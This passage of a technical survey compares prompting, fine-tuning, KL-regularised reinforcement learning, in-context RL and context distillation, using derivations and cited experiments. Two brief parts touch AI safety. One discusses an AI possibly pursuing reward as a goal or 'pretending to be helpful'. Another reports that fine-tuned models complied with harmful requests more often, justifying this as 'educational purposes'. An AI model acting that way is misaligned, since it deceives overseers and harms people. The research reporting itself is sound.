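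The difference in models could also explain part of the conflict. Gemini 1.5 Flash is a commercial model trained to follow instructions, while Ghosh and colleagues used small open models without that training. The 8-billion-parameter Gemini failed on syllogisms, which suggests that the choice of model matters. Running both kinds of task on the same models would separate the two explanations, but neither study did so.

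### Hundreds of examples in one prompt

A comparison with equal numbers of examples is not always the practical one, because fine-tuning can use data that would not fit in a context window. *When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026) puts the choice in terms of learning curves. Let $L_A(m)$ be the expected loss of prompting with $m$ examples, and $L_B(m)$ that of fine-tuning on $m$ examples. If the context holds $N$ examples and $n$ are available for training, fine-tuning wins exactly when

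$$L_B(n) < L_A(N)$$

The answer depends on how quickly each method's error falls as examples are added. When context windows grew to hundreds of thousands of tokens, researchers began to test many-shot prompts, which contain hundreds or thousands of demonstrations. In 2024, Agarwal and colleagues (*Many-Shot In-Context Learning*) and Bertsch and colleagues (*In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*) found that prompts this long could still improve performance on difficult datasets. Ghosh and colleagues count the Bertsch paper among the studies that favour prompting, and suggest that fine-tuning had made the models forget some of their general knowledge of language.

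In *Many-Shot In-Context Learning in Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024), Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of examples on nine of ten datasets. On such a curve, going from 500 to 1,000 examples adds no more accuracy than going from 5 to 10. GPT-4o's gains were less steady.

In later studies, adding demonstrations helped only up to a point. *Beyond Many-Shot Translation* (2026) tested translation into languages with little training data, using contexts of up to a million tokens. The gains levelled off at around 16,000 to 65,000 tokens of demonstrations, and quality fell near the limit of the context window. In *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* (2025), performance rose and then declined, dropping sharply beyond 900 examples. The same study found that three examples in a prompt could match fine-tuning on 5,000, so it recommends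 prompting when data are scarce and fine-tuning when there are more.

Ghosh and colleagues looked for the point at which adding examples to a prompt stops helping. They compared a model's loss on new strings with its loss on strings already in the prompt, which it can partly copy. For most models, the two losses eventually became equal, and further examples brought no improvement. Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B got worse as the prompt approached their limit of 128,000 tokens.

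These plateaus depend on training as well as architecture. *MachineLearningLM* (2025) describes a model that received extra pretraining for many-shot prompts. Its accuracy improved by over 15% between 8 and 512 demonstrations and kept rising up to 1,024. Over the same range, GPT-5-mini gained 4.7% and o3-mini 1.8%. Developers have since replaced both models, so current ones may stop improving at quite different points.

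Because the curves vary so much, a developer may do best to measure them. *When Thoughts Become Memory* proposes a test that scores both methods on new queries one at a time and stops once the evidence for either one reaches $1/\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the threshold is 20, and the chance of wrongly declaring that method the winner is at most 5%.

### When fine-tuning becomes cheaper

A rough calculation shows how many queries it takes before fine-tuning pays for itself. Liu and colleagues use a standard estimate for a model with $N$ parameters, $2N$ arithmetic operations per token to run it and $6N$ to train it. Suppose the examples contain $T$ tokens and fine-tuning makes $E$ passes through them. Training then takes $6NET$ operations. Without stored keys and values, the examples add $2NT$ operations to each query, so fine-tuning becomes cheaper after

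$$\frac{6NET}{2NT} = 3E \text{ queries}$$

Neither model size nor the number of examples matters. With the 40 epochs that Mosbach and colleagues used, the crossover comes after 120 queries.

Liu and colleagues report a much earlier crossover, at about 20 queries, but they compare training T0 with prompting the far larger GPT-3. They trained T0 for almost 200 passes through a typical dataset, so the crossover would come after about 600 queries if the prompted model were the same size as T0.

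Storing the keys and values changes the result far more, because the examples then add only some extra attention to the cost of each new token. This takes about $4TLd$ operations in a model with $L$ layers and vectors of length $d$. For GPT-3, which has 96 layers and vectors of length 12,288, 4,000 tokens of examples add only about 5% to the cost of each new token. If a query has 100 tokens and fine-tuning takes 40 epochs, the crossover moves from 120 queries to

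$$\frac{6NET}{100 \times 4TLd} \approx 90{,}000$$

But memory may be the tighter limit. Liu and colleagues calculate that storing the keys and values for 32 examples of 512 tokens each would take 144 gigabytes for GPT-3 at full precision, while the vectors they trained for T0 take 4.2 megabytes per task. A service that handles many different tasks may therefore run out of memory for its prompts long before any one task reaches 90,000 queries.

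## How does learning from rewards compare with conditioning on examples?

A demonstration gives the model an answer, while a reward only grades an answer the model has already written. Yet for one common form of reinforcement learning, the optimal result has the same formula as a Bayesian update on evidence. Real training runs can miss that result in several ways.

### The optimum under a KL penalty

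KL-regularised RL maximises the expected reward minus a price for moving away from the original model. For a given prompt, let $\pi_0(y)$ be the original model's probability of answer $y$, $\pi(y)$ the trained model's probability, and $r(y)$ the reward. The objective is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

where $\beta$ sets the price. Collecting both terms under one sum gives

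$$J(\pi) = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

The denominators don't add up to one, but dividing them by their total, $Z$, turns them into a probability distribution:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

Only the last term depends on $\pi$. It is zero when $\pi = \pi^*$ and negative otherwise, so the best policy is $\pi^*$, the original distribution tilted towards answers with high rewards.

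Suppose the original model gives two answers probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and their rewards are 0 and 1. With $\beta = 0.5$, the factor $e^{r/\beta}$ is 1 for the first answer and $e^2 = 7.4$ for the second. The products are 0.8 and 1.48, which become 0.35 and 0.65 after division by their total. At this $\beta$, leaving the model unchanged scores about 0.20 on the objective, and so does always giving the rewarded answer, because the penalty then uses up most of the reward. The optimum scores 0.41. As $\beta$ approaches zero, all the probability goes to the rewarded answer:

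| $\beta$ | Probability of the rewarded answer |
|---|---|
| Very large | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 |
| 0.25 | 0.93 |
| 0.1 | 0.9998 |

### Why the optimum is a posterior

Korbak and colleagues read this formula as Bayes' rule. The prior is $\pi_0$, and the evidence is an event $O$, roughly "this output is good", which has probability $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ given output $y$. A probability can't exceed 1, so no reward can be positive. If some are, we can subtract the same number from every reward without changing $\pi^*$. In the example, rewards of −1 and 0 give likelihoods of 0.135 and 1, so the posterior probability of the second answer is $0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.135) = 0.65$, as before.

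For example, if $r$ is the log-probability that a text is inoffensive and $\beta = 1$, then $\pi^*$ is the original model's distribution conditioned on the text being inoffensive. When the judgement is yes or no, a program can sample from this kind of posterior without training by generating texts and discarding the unacceptable ones. Korbak and colleagues treat filtering samples and adjusting weights with KL-regularised RL as two ways to approximate the same target.

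They also argue that RL is the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models. Maximising reward without a KL term makes the model's outputs degenerate, while related methods that fit a target distribution without maximising any reward work about as well as KL-regularised RL. This view describes the objective differently but leaves the training computation unchanged.

They also mention that the expected reward rises during training roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from $\pi_0$, which their account does not explain. The tilting formula gives this relation when rewards under $\pi_0$ follow a normal distribution. If the standard deviation is $\sigma$, the optimum for a given $\beta$ has an expected reward $\sigma^2/\beta$ higher than the original model's and a KL divergence of $\sigma^2/(2\beta^2)$, so the gain is $\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$. This would explain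 the regularity if training passed close to the optima for smaller and smaller $\beta$, but it may not do so.

### Demonstrations as a reward

Conditioning on demonstrations fits the same formula. By Bayes' rule,

$$p(y \mid D, x) = \frac{p(y \mid x)\; p(D \mid x, y)}{p(D \mid x)}$$

If $\pi_0(y) = p(y \mid x)$, the prediction without demonstrations, and $r(y) = \beta \log p(D \mid x, y)$, then $e^{r(y)/\beta} = p(D \mid x, y)$ and $Z = p(D \mid x)$, so $\pi^*(y)$ equals $p(y \mid D, x)$. An answer's implied reward is high if the demonstrations would be likely in a text where that answer is correct. Demonstrations that are 7.4 times as likely under the second answer as under the first would change the probabilities from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.35 and 0.65, as the reward did.

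In the earlier example with a nationality task and ordinary prose, three demonstrations raised the probability of "Polish" from 0.135 to 0.84. Those demonstrations are about 34 times as likely if "Polish" is the right continuation as if it isn't. This ratio grows with more demonstrations but never exceeds 58, because "Polish" is only 90% certain even when the task is known. The effect of a reward has no such limit, because the reward is divided by $\beta$, which can be made as small as needed.

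The identity relates the resulting distributions, not the mechanisms that produce them, and it is easy to satisfy. Any two distributions that give positive probability to the same answers differ by a tilt, because one can set $r(y)$ to $\beta$ times the log of their ratio. For a Bayesian predictor, the implied reward follows from its prior and likelihoods. For a real language model, one can always compute a reward afterwards from the change in its predictions, whether or not that change was sensible.

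### Where the likeness ends

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) takes its rewards from a model trained to predict which of two texts a person would prefer. The thesis *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) points out that prompting is conditioning by definition, whereas RLHF is conditioning only when its objective is fully maximized.

Unlike conditioning, RL has to find weights that produce $\pi^*$, and the same weights have to serve every other prompt too. There may be no weights that reproduce $\pi^*$ exactly, so the result can depend on how the objective penalises different errors. KL-regularised RL minimises $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$, which averages over the model's own outputs. Suppose $\pi^*$ gives two answers a probability of 0.5 each, and the trained model always gives the first. This divergence is then only $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. SFT on data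 from $\pi^*$ instead minimises $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi)$, which would be infinite here because the model never gives the second answer. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) uses this asymmetry to explain why models trained by RL often settle on a few kinds of output.

Many training runs also use little or no KL penalty. With $\beta = 0$, the formula predicts collapse onto the best answers, but training usually stops well before that. Common RL methods limit the size of each step, though they measure it from the previous version of the model rather than the original. Hubinger and colleagues cite experiments in which an explicit penalty gave no more true reward than stopping early at the same KL divergence. They suspect any restraint on the divergence works about equally well in practice, but they don't believe the exact Bayesian result holds for these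 implicit restraints.

The largest difference is that rewards can give a model information that is in neither its training data nor its prompt. Suppose a lock has a four-digit code that appears nowhere in the training data, so the model gives each possible code a probability of 1 in 10,000. A prompt helps only if it contains information about the code. The lock supplies that information when it opens, but at this success rate the model would need about 10,000 attempts on average to receive its first reward. Similarly, a program that tests software or checks proofs can reward an answer that nobody had written down and to which the original model gave a low probability.

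### The RLHF conditioning hypothesis

Even if training does not reach $\pi^*$ exactly, the trained model might behave like the pretrained model under some condition. Hubinger and colleagues call this the RLHF conditioning hypothesis and judge it "plausible, but uncertain". The hypothesis matters for safety because, if it holds, developers can choose rewards that correspond to a safe condition. If RL instead produces a system that pursues high reward as a goal, changing the condition may not alter that goal.

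RL might not act like conditioning, because it could turn a pretrained model's machinery for predicting people who plan into the model's own way of choosing outputs. A prompt also supplies the condition as text, whereas an RL-trained model has to store it in its weights, where a simple goal might take less space than a complicated condition. It is hard to know which condition a reward selects. Rewarding pictures of cats amounts to conditioning on a cat, but a reward for helpfulness fits both "this is a very helpful AI" and "this is an AI pretending to be helpful".

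### Learning from rewards in the context

In the lock example, a prompt could list the codes that already failed. In-context reinforcement learning works this way. The context holds past actions and their rewards, and a model with frozen weights uses this record to choose better actions.

Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, trained a transformer to learn from rewards in context by imitating an ordinary RL algorithm. They saved the algorithm's history of attempts as it learned each of many tasks, then trained the transformer to predict each action from the observations, actions and rewards before it. The attempts in a history are poor at first and competent by the end, so predicting the actions well requires predicting how they will improve.

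One test used a nine-by-nine grid with an invisible key and an invisible door. The agent earned a reward for reaching the key and another for then reaching the door. The key and door could be arranged in 6,561 ways, and the training data included fewer than 2,000 of them. With its weights frozen, the transformer improved from one attempt to the next and came close to the best possible score on arrangements that were mostly absent from its training data. A transformer trained only on expert play failed to explore or learn in most settings, since expert play contains no improvement to imitate. Near-optimal learning in these experiments also required a context long enough to hold two to four whole attempts.

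The transformer needed fewer steps than the algorithm it imitated, although that algorithm eventually scored slightly higher. Laskin and colleagues sped up the transformer's progress by training it on every tenth attempt in a history, so that it learned to improve in larger jumps.

### Thompson sampling from supervised training

The link to Bayes' rule is clearer in a simpler setting, the bandit problem. A player faces several slot machines, or arms, with unknown payouts and has to balance trying new arms against pulling the one that looks best. Regret is the expected payout lost by not always pulling the best arm.

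Suppose arm A pays out half the time, and arm B pays out either 80% or 20% of the time, with equal prior probability. If the first pull of B fails, the probability that B is the 80% arm drops to 0.2. A player who always picks the arm with the higher expected payout then never pulls B again. Thompson sampling, a method from 1933, draws one possibility from the posterior and pulls the arm that would be best if it were true. It pulls each arm with the probability that the arm is best, so it has a 0.2 chance of trying B on the next pull.

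Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, showed that ordinary supervised training can lead to the same behaviour. Their decision-pretrained transformer (DPT) trains on many sampled tasks. For each task $\tau$, the network receives a record $D$ of actions and rewards and has to predict the best action $a^*$, which the training program knows. By the earlier derivation for log loss, the best possible prediction is

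$$M(a \mid D) = \sum_\tau p(\tau \mid D)\; p(a^* = a \mid \tau)$$

This is the posterior probability that $a$ is the best action, so sampling from the network's output is Thompson sampling. The training data contain no examples of deliberate exploration, but the network still explores because its output spreads probability across actions when the best one is uncertain.

Their main theorem extends this to tasks with many steps. If the network fits its pretraining distribution exactly, its actions have the same distribution as those of posterior sampling, which draws one possible task at the start of an attempt and acts as if it were the real one until the end. The theorem also requires that whoever collected the record chose actions using only what they had observed, because the choices of an expert who knew the task would themselves be evidence about it.

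For multi-step tasks, the network must also receive the states and actions so far in the current attempt. Otherwise it could act on one guess about the task at the first step and a different guess at the second. Lee and colleagues trained a version without this information, so it only approximates posterior sampling outside bandit problems.

On five-armed bandits, the network's regret matched that of Thompson sampling and of a standard method that adds a bonus for uncertainty. The network also did well at finding a hidden goal in a ten-by-ten grid, although the theorem does not strictly apply there. Given records of random movement with an average reward of 1.1, it earned 61.5 on goals it had not trained on.

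Lin, Bai and Mei (2024), in *Transformers as Decision Makers*, analyse algorithm distillation and DPT together. In each, the transformer learns to output the average of an expert's action probabilities given the record so far. The expert is a learning algorithm in algorithm distillation and someone who knows the task in DPT. The error grows with the mismatch between the expert and the algorithm that collected the data. They also prove that transformers can approximate Thompson sampling and a related method when payouts are linear. Their construction for the related method solves ridge regression by accelerated gradient descent, so here too the Bayesian and algorithmic accounts describe the same network.

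### Good decisions without Bayesian beliefs

Exact fit is a strong assumption, and in October 2026 Chen and colleagues tested what happens without it. In a bandit problem with normally distributed rewards and known noise, a Bayesian needs only two numbers for each arm, the number of pulls and the total reward. Sorting the record by reward doesn't change these numbers, and neither does replacing an arm's rewards with different ones that have the same average. Chen and colleagues compared DPT's action probabilities before and after such changes in 5,000 environments per test. In every test, with records of 25 to 500 pulls, the average difference was statistically significant.

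They also applied the martingale test, which earlier work had used on language models. The test requires the network to generate rewards as well as actions. DPT can't generate rewards, so they built two variants with an extra output for them. DPT′ learns to predict the best action and its reward, while GDPT learns to predict the next action and reward in a record produced by Thompson sampling. DPT′ failed every martingale test, and GDPT failed all but two.

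The failure of DPT′ is weak evidence, because even a perfectly trained version might fail. If it learns rewards only from the best arm in each environment, it generates rewards for each arm as if that arm were the best. In the example with arms A and B, an imagined pull of B would then succeed 80% of the time. The average probability that B is best would rise from 0.5 to $0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.68$, although the imagined pull provides no new information. GDPT avoids this problem because it trains on rewards from whichever arm the player pulled, so its failures are stronger evidence.

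GDPT's regret on normally distributed rewards stayed close to that of Thompson sampling, and DPT′'s choices from a fixed record were of similar quality to Thompson sampling's, but both networks' action probabilities differed from those of Thompson sampling. Matching a Bayesian method's performance is therefore not enough to show that a network is Bayesian. The size of the difference is less clear from the tests, because with a sample of 5,000 even a small difference can be highly significant.

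Sensitivity to order was not the main cause. Chen and colleagues rebuilt DPT and DPT′ so that reordering the record could not affect the output, and both still failed when the rewards changed but their averages stayed the same.

### Training the weights changes how a model reads examples

Fine-tuning also affects how a model learns from demonstrations in its prompt, because it changes the weights that process them. Akata, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) studied this in *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models*, using functions drawn from Gaussian processes, for which the Bayesian prediction is known. They gave Qwen3 models up to 49 noisy points from a function and asked for the value at a new input. The models' errors generally approached those of the exact Bayesian method as the number of points grew, and were well below the expected error of copying the value at the nearest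 point.

The models' predictions fitted a prior over rough functions better than one over smooth functions. This is partly an effect of the measure, because a prior over rough functions allows a wider range of predictions. Even the predictions of an exact method that assumed smoothness were more probable under the rough prior. After a correction for this effect, the rough prior no longer fitted better in some cases, but the models' predictions still leaned towards functions that vary over short distances.

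Akata and colleagues then trained the 8-billion-parameter model on prompts with points from smooth functions. They trained one version with SFT on the correct values and another with GRPO, without a KL penalty, rewarding predictions for being close to the correct value. Both versions made smaller errors on new smooth functions than before training, however many demonstrations the prompt contained, so training had improved their ability to learn from a prompt, not just their knowledge of particular functions. On rough functions, the SFT version's predictions tended to fit the Bayesian reference less well than before training, while the GRPO version's predictions fitted it better.

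Akata and colleagues take this as a sign that SFT overfits and RL generalises, but the two versions also received different information. If the correct value is 0.50, the reward for 0.49 is much higher than the reward for 0.90. SFT treats the value as text, and its loss doesn't directly account for how close a wrong number is. SFT also trains the model to reproduce noisy values, whereas a reward for small errors favours the middle of the range, where the Bayesian reference puts the highest probability. Part of GRPO's advantage may therefore come from its reward rather than from RL itself.

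### Does SFT memorise while RL generalises?

The slogan "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes" comes from a 2025 paper by Chu and colleagues. In one of their tasks, a card game, the model had to combine four numbers to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings counted as 10 during training. When they counted as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, models trained by SFT often failed, while models that received RL after SFT did better.

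Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, reproduced the failure of SFT and traced it to prompts that never varied. They also used Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. After training with the commands "up", "down", "left" and "right", most models' accuracy fell to nearly zero when the instructions replaced these words with numbers. When the researchers scored answers to the new instructions by the old commands, accuracy was almost as high as on the training task, which showed that the models could still solve the puzzle but kept using the old commands.

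Reading an instruction that is the same in every example does not lower the loss, so the models got no training signal to read it. Xie and colleagues' single-concept networks likewise got no signal to learn from demonstrations. To fix this, Lin, Sang and colleagues used a method similar to symbol tuning. They replaced the four commands with random words in each training example and stated the words' meanings in the prompt. Accuracy improved markedly on unfamiliar instructions and changed little on the original task. Keeping the model close to its starting point during SFT also helped, but less.

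Training on varied prompts did not enable the model to solve harder puzzles, such as larger grids with more boxes. For these, the researchers trained on worked solutions that included reasoning. With both changes, SFT matched or beat RL on their two tasks. But the worked solutions came from a model they had first trained with RL on the same task, and they kept only the solutions with correct answers. The result therefore shows that SFT can pass on what RL has found, but not that SFT can replace RL.

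Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, add that short training runs can be misleading. They fine-tuned pretrained models on 20,480 mathematics problems with long reasoning. After one pass through the data, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model had improved greatly at mathematics but little on some other subjects, and it had got worse at following instructions. With further training, many scores that had dropped at first recovered and rose above their original level. The table shows the model's scores in per cent before training and after eight passes through three different datasets:

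| Test | Before | Long reasoning on mathematics | Lower-quality solutions | Long reasoning on a number game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME24) | 14.7 | 66.0 | 14.0 | 41.7 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 37.5 | 55.1 | 20.4 | 43.8 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | 44.1 | 63.3 | 38.4 | 53.0 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 64.2 | 68.9 | 52.8 | 61.3 |

The number game contains no science or programming, so the gains on those tests probably come from habits such as checking a result and backtracking. Weaker models given the same mathematics data gained little or got worse, and tended to write longer answers without reasoning better.

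Repetition also helped more than variety when the number of training steps was fixed. Eight passes through about 2,560 problems gave 59.9% on the science test, compared with 46.8% for one pass through the full set. The opposite would be expected if repeated SFT mainly caused memorisation, although very aggressive training did eventually lower scores on most tests.

Ren and colleagues' results weaken the claim that SFT can't generalise, but they don't show that it generalises as well as RL, because the study trained no model by RL. They also found that models complied with harmful requests more often after training on long reasoning, sometimes reasoning first that the answer would serve "educational purposes". The increase was much smaller when the training data contained the same mathematics solutions without the reasoning.

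## Can what a model infers from a prompt be moved into its weights?

The effect of a prompt ends when the program clears the context. Context distillation tries to make it last, by training a model without the examples to give the predictions it gave with them. It minimises

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim Q}\; \mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid D, x;\theta_0)\,\big\|\, p(\cdot \mid x;\theta)\big)$$

where $Q$ is a distribution of queries, which need no labels. The frozen model with $D$ in its context is the teacher, and the model in training, without $D$, is the student. Both start with the same weights.

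### Copying the prompted model

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) introduced the technique in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* to replace a 4,600-word prompt containing 14 invented conversations between a person and a helpful assistant. They use a toy example to explain why fine-tuning on the prompt itself would not have the same effect. A language model prompted with the numbers 1 to 63 gives a very high probability to 64 as the next number. Fine-tuning on that list makes such lists more probable, but it doesn't make the model begin a new text with 64.

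The training targets differ too. In the earlier example, demonstrations might change the probabilities of "born", "a" and "Polish" from (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) to (0.1, 0.1, 0.8). Supervised fine-tuning on the demonstrations trains on the questions about Einstein and Gandhi, and pushes the probability of each label towards 1. Distillation can train on the question about Curie directly. The step on the logits is the teacher's probabilities minus the student's, initially $(-0.6, -0.1, 0.7)$, and it shrinks to zero as the student's probabilities approach the teacher's, including 0.8 for "Polish". The student therefore reproduces the teacher's remaining uncertainty, along with any mistakes.

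Askell and colleagues found that distillation reduced toxic output about as much as the prompt did, but crowd workers preferred the prompted model in about 53% of comparisons.

Snell, Klein and Zhong (2022), in *Learning by Distilling Context*, tested distillation on labelled examples. Their 6.7-billion-parameter model had to turn English questions about a database into SQL, a query language, and it generated its own practice questions. The table gives the percentage of correct queries:

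| Method | 4 examples | 8 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Examples in the prompt | 27.7 | 28.2 |
| No examples, before training | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| No examples, after distillation | 22.1 | 27.9 |
| No examples, after fine-tuning on them | 13.4 | 18.9 |

With eight examples, distillation kept nearly all of the prompt's benefit, while ordinary fine-tuning kept about two thirds. Distillation can also combine more examples than one prompt can hold. Snell and colleagues gave the teacher a different four of eight examples each time. This raised the student's score from 14.2% to 16.2%, even though the student already had four examples in its own prompt.

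### Demonstrations as a teacher

As in SFT, the student in these experiments trains on text it did not write, which is a drawback. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, let the student write the answer without the context, then compared its probabilities for each token with the teacher's. The context was a model's notes on its earlier attempts. In a game about crossing a frozen lake, Qwen3-1.7B won 6.3% of the time without notes and 31.4% with them. After distillation, the student won 35.2% of the time when trained on the teacher's text and 38.3% when trained on its own. An exact copy of the teacher would have stayed at 31.4%, so training did more than move the notes into the weights.

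*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to expert demonstrations, using a method called self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT). The teacher's prompt contains a question, an expert's answer to it, and a request for a new answer in the model's own words. This gives the teacher more help than a few-shot prompt would, because the demonstration answers the same question. The student receives only the question and writes an answer, and training moves its next-token probabilities towards the teacher's. The teacher's weights are a slow-moving average of the student's. A frozen teacher gave worse results, and using the student's current weights for the teacher made training unstable.

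The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on one skill at a time, then retested it on six older benchmarks, where it had averaged 65.5% before training:

| New skill | Before | After SFT | After SDFT | Old benchmarks after SFT | Old benchmarks after SDFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry questions | 32.1 | 66.2 | 70.2 | 53.4 | 64.5 |
| Calling software tools | 42.9 | 63.2 | 70.6 | 56.0 | 65.4 |
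| Medical questions | 30.1 | 35.5 | 40.2 | 60.2 | 65.4 |

SFT lowered the model's average score on the old benchmarks by 5 to 12 points, and SDFT lowered it by at most one. Some individual scores fell further. After the chemistry training, the score for following instructions fell from 74.3% to 66.8% with SDFT, and to 35.3% with SFT. When one model learned all three skills in turn, it began to lose each skill as soon as training moved to the next with SFT, but largely kept them with SDFT.

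SDFT also taught the model new facts from Wikipedia articles on natural disasters in 2025. It reached 89% on direct questions, compared with 80% for SFT and 91% for the original model with the right article in its prompt. On questions that used the facts indirectly, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid that year, SDFT scored 98% and SFT 80%. Like training on a model's own inferences, SDFT uses what the model can work out in context to improve what it learns in its weights.

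SDFT therefore depends on how well the model learns in context. On the chemistry questions, it scored below SFT with a 3-billion-parameter model, but four points above it with 7 billion parameters and seven points above it with 14 billion. It also took about four times as long to run. The SFT runs made only one or two passes through the data, so longer training might have improved SFT's results. However, the late recoveries that Ren and colleagues saw came from data with long reasoning, and Shenfeld and colleagues mostly saw no gain from a second pass.

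### How close this comes to reinforcement learning

Once the student trains on its own samples, the method looks a lot like RL. Write $p_T$ for the teacher's distribution and $p_\theta$ for the student's. Minimising $\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta \,\|\, p_T)$, known as the reverse KL, gives the REINFORCE update with the reward

$$r(y) = \log p_T(y \mid x, c) - \log p_\theta(y \mid x)$$

where $c$ is the expert's answer. With the probabilities from the nationality example, "Polish" earns $\log(0.8/0.1) = 2.1$, "a" earns $-0.7$ and "born" earns $-1.9$. As the student approaches the teacher, every reward approaches zero, so training settles at 0.8 instead of collapsing onto "Polish".

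Shenfeld and colleagues derive this reward from the tilting identity by assuming that the model given the demonstration approximates the best policy under a KL penalty. They tested the assumption on the tool-calling task. The demonstration raised the model's success rate from 42% to 100%, which is unsurprising because the prompt contains the correct call. The more informative result is that the model's distribution stayed close to the original, with a KL divergence of 0.68 nats, compared with 1.26 for a model trained by SFT.

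The algorithm they ran is close to RL but not the same. The derivation uses the reverse KL, but they ran the forward KL, which swaps teacher and student and worked better in practice. Their gradient also ignores how the choice of one token affects later ones. Unlike the reward from the lock in the earlier example, the reward here contains no information beyond the model and its context.

### New facts and missing solutions

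The reverse KL has the same weakness as RL on rare answers. Cho, Jeon and Choo (2026), in *Adaptive-Policy Distillation*, give its gradient on the logit of token $a$ as

$$p_\theta(a)\left[\log \frac{p_\theta(a)}{p_T(a)} - \mathrm{KL}(p_\theta \,\|\, p_T)\right]$$

Suppose there are only two possible tokens, and the teacher gives the correct one a probability of 0.99 while the student gives it 0.001. A gradient step with a learning rate of 1 raises the student's logit for the correct token by 0.011 under the reverse KL and 0.989 under the forward KL.

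To test this, Cho and colleagues gave the teacher a list of 64 random codes that the student could learn only through training. In the easiest setting, students trained with the forward KL learned the codes within 100 steps, while those trained with the reverse KL were still improving at step 400. Even with the forward KL, students that trained on their own samples failed once codes grew beyond a few dozen tokens. This happened because a student that starts the code ABCD with X gets no practice at continuing from A in the rest of that attempt.

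On questions about research papers, Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.15 without the paper and 0.76 with it, on a scale from 0 to 1 that measures overlap with the correct answer. Distillation on the student's own text with the reverse KL reached only 0.39. Another method reached 0.56, recovering about two thirds of the gain from having the paper. It shifts towards the teacher's text and the forward KL wherever the two models' predictions differ strongly. *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (2026) describes a student trained with the reverse KL that carried out every step of a lookup procedure in the right format but retrieved wrong numbers, such as 0135 instead of 8135. SDFT's success with the disaster articles may be partly due to its use of the forward KL.

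A further difficulty arises when each query has its own context. A fixed prompt $D$ is the same for all queries, so a student with enough capacity could in principle match the teacher exactly. If the context is the solution to the query, the student would have to know the solution already. Under the forward KL, the best it can do is average over the demonstrations it might have received:

$$p^*(y \mid x) = \sum_c P(c \mid x)\; p_T(y \mid x, c)$$

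If an ideal predictor had generated the demonstrations itself, this average would equal $p(y \mid x)$ and training would change nothing. The student learns only from the difference between the expert's answers and its own.

Averaging can also teach the student habits that make it less accurate. A teacher with the solution in its context rarely needs words like "wait" or "maybe", but a student without the solution may need to stop and check. Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, trained five reasoning models this way, and all five got worse at competition mathematics. Qwen3-8B's score fell from 63.5% to 57.8%. The students copied the teacher's short answers but not its accuracy. For the smallest model, training with a larger teacher raised the score from 37.2% to 39.2% when the teacher didn't have the solution, but lowered it to 35.0%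 when the teacher did.

SDFT raised the score of Olmo-3-7B-Think, a reasoning model, from 31.2% to 43.7% on medical questions. Kaur and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter OLMo reasoning model lost only 0.8 points on mathematics, so the results conflict less than they first appear to. Medical questions may also depend less than mathematics on trying several lines of reasoning.

Even when accuracy rises, the context may not be the reason. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) compared teachers that were given worked solutions with teachers that weren't, and those without solutions often did as well or better. The gains depended mainly on whether the teacher used its long reasoning mode.

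### What the transfer loses

The distillation loss constrains the student only on queries from $Q$, so its behavior on other queries can change arbitrarily, much as a static weight patch can fail on queries outside its sample. Snell and colleagues saw this when they tried to overwrite a distilled context. They taught a model to link index numbers to four tasks, then shuffled the numbers and distilled again. When each number appeared only with inputs from its own task, the model scored 68% with the right number and 61% with a wrong one, so it was mostly ignoring the number and relying on the type of text. When they mixed the inputs, it scored 70% with the right number and 16% with a wrong one.

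Like any change to the weights, a distilled prompt can be undone only by overwriting it with further training or reloading the old weights. Distillation can also teach the student to respond as if it had the teacher's context. Some SDFT students began answers with "Based on the text..." when there was no text. Excluding the first few tokens of the answer from the loss mostly fixed this.

The objective also doesn't constrain how the student behaves when the context comes back. In *When Context Returns*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) put the original context back into the prompts of distilled models, and accuracy clearly fell in 8 of 14 configurations. The student got some questions wrong that it had answered correctly without the context. Adding a loss term that keeps the answers with and without the context close together reduced this harm in 12 of the 14.

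### Updating the weights and keeping the prompt

Test-time training (TTT) avoids some of these losses by making the change temporary. It takes gradient steps on a prompt's demonstrations, answers the query with the demonstrations still in the context, and then discards the update. The predictor is $p(y \mid D, x;\theta_D)$, as in Bornschein and colleagues' combined method, but $\theta_D$ comes from the few examples in a single prompt.

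Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, turn those examples into many small exercises. Each one hides a label and asks for it, given the other demonstrations:

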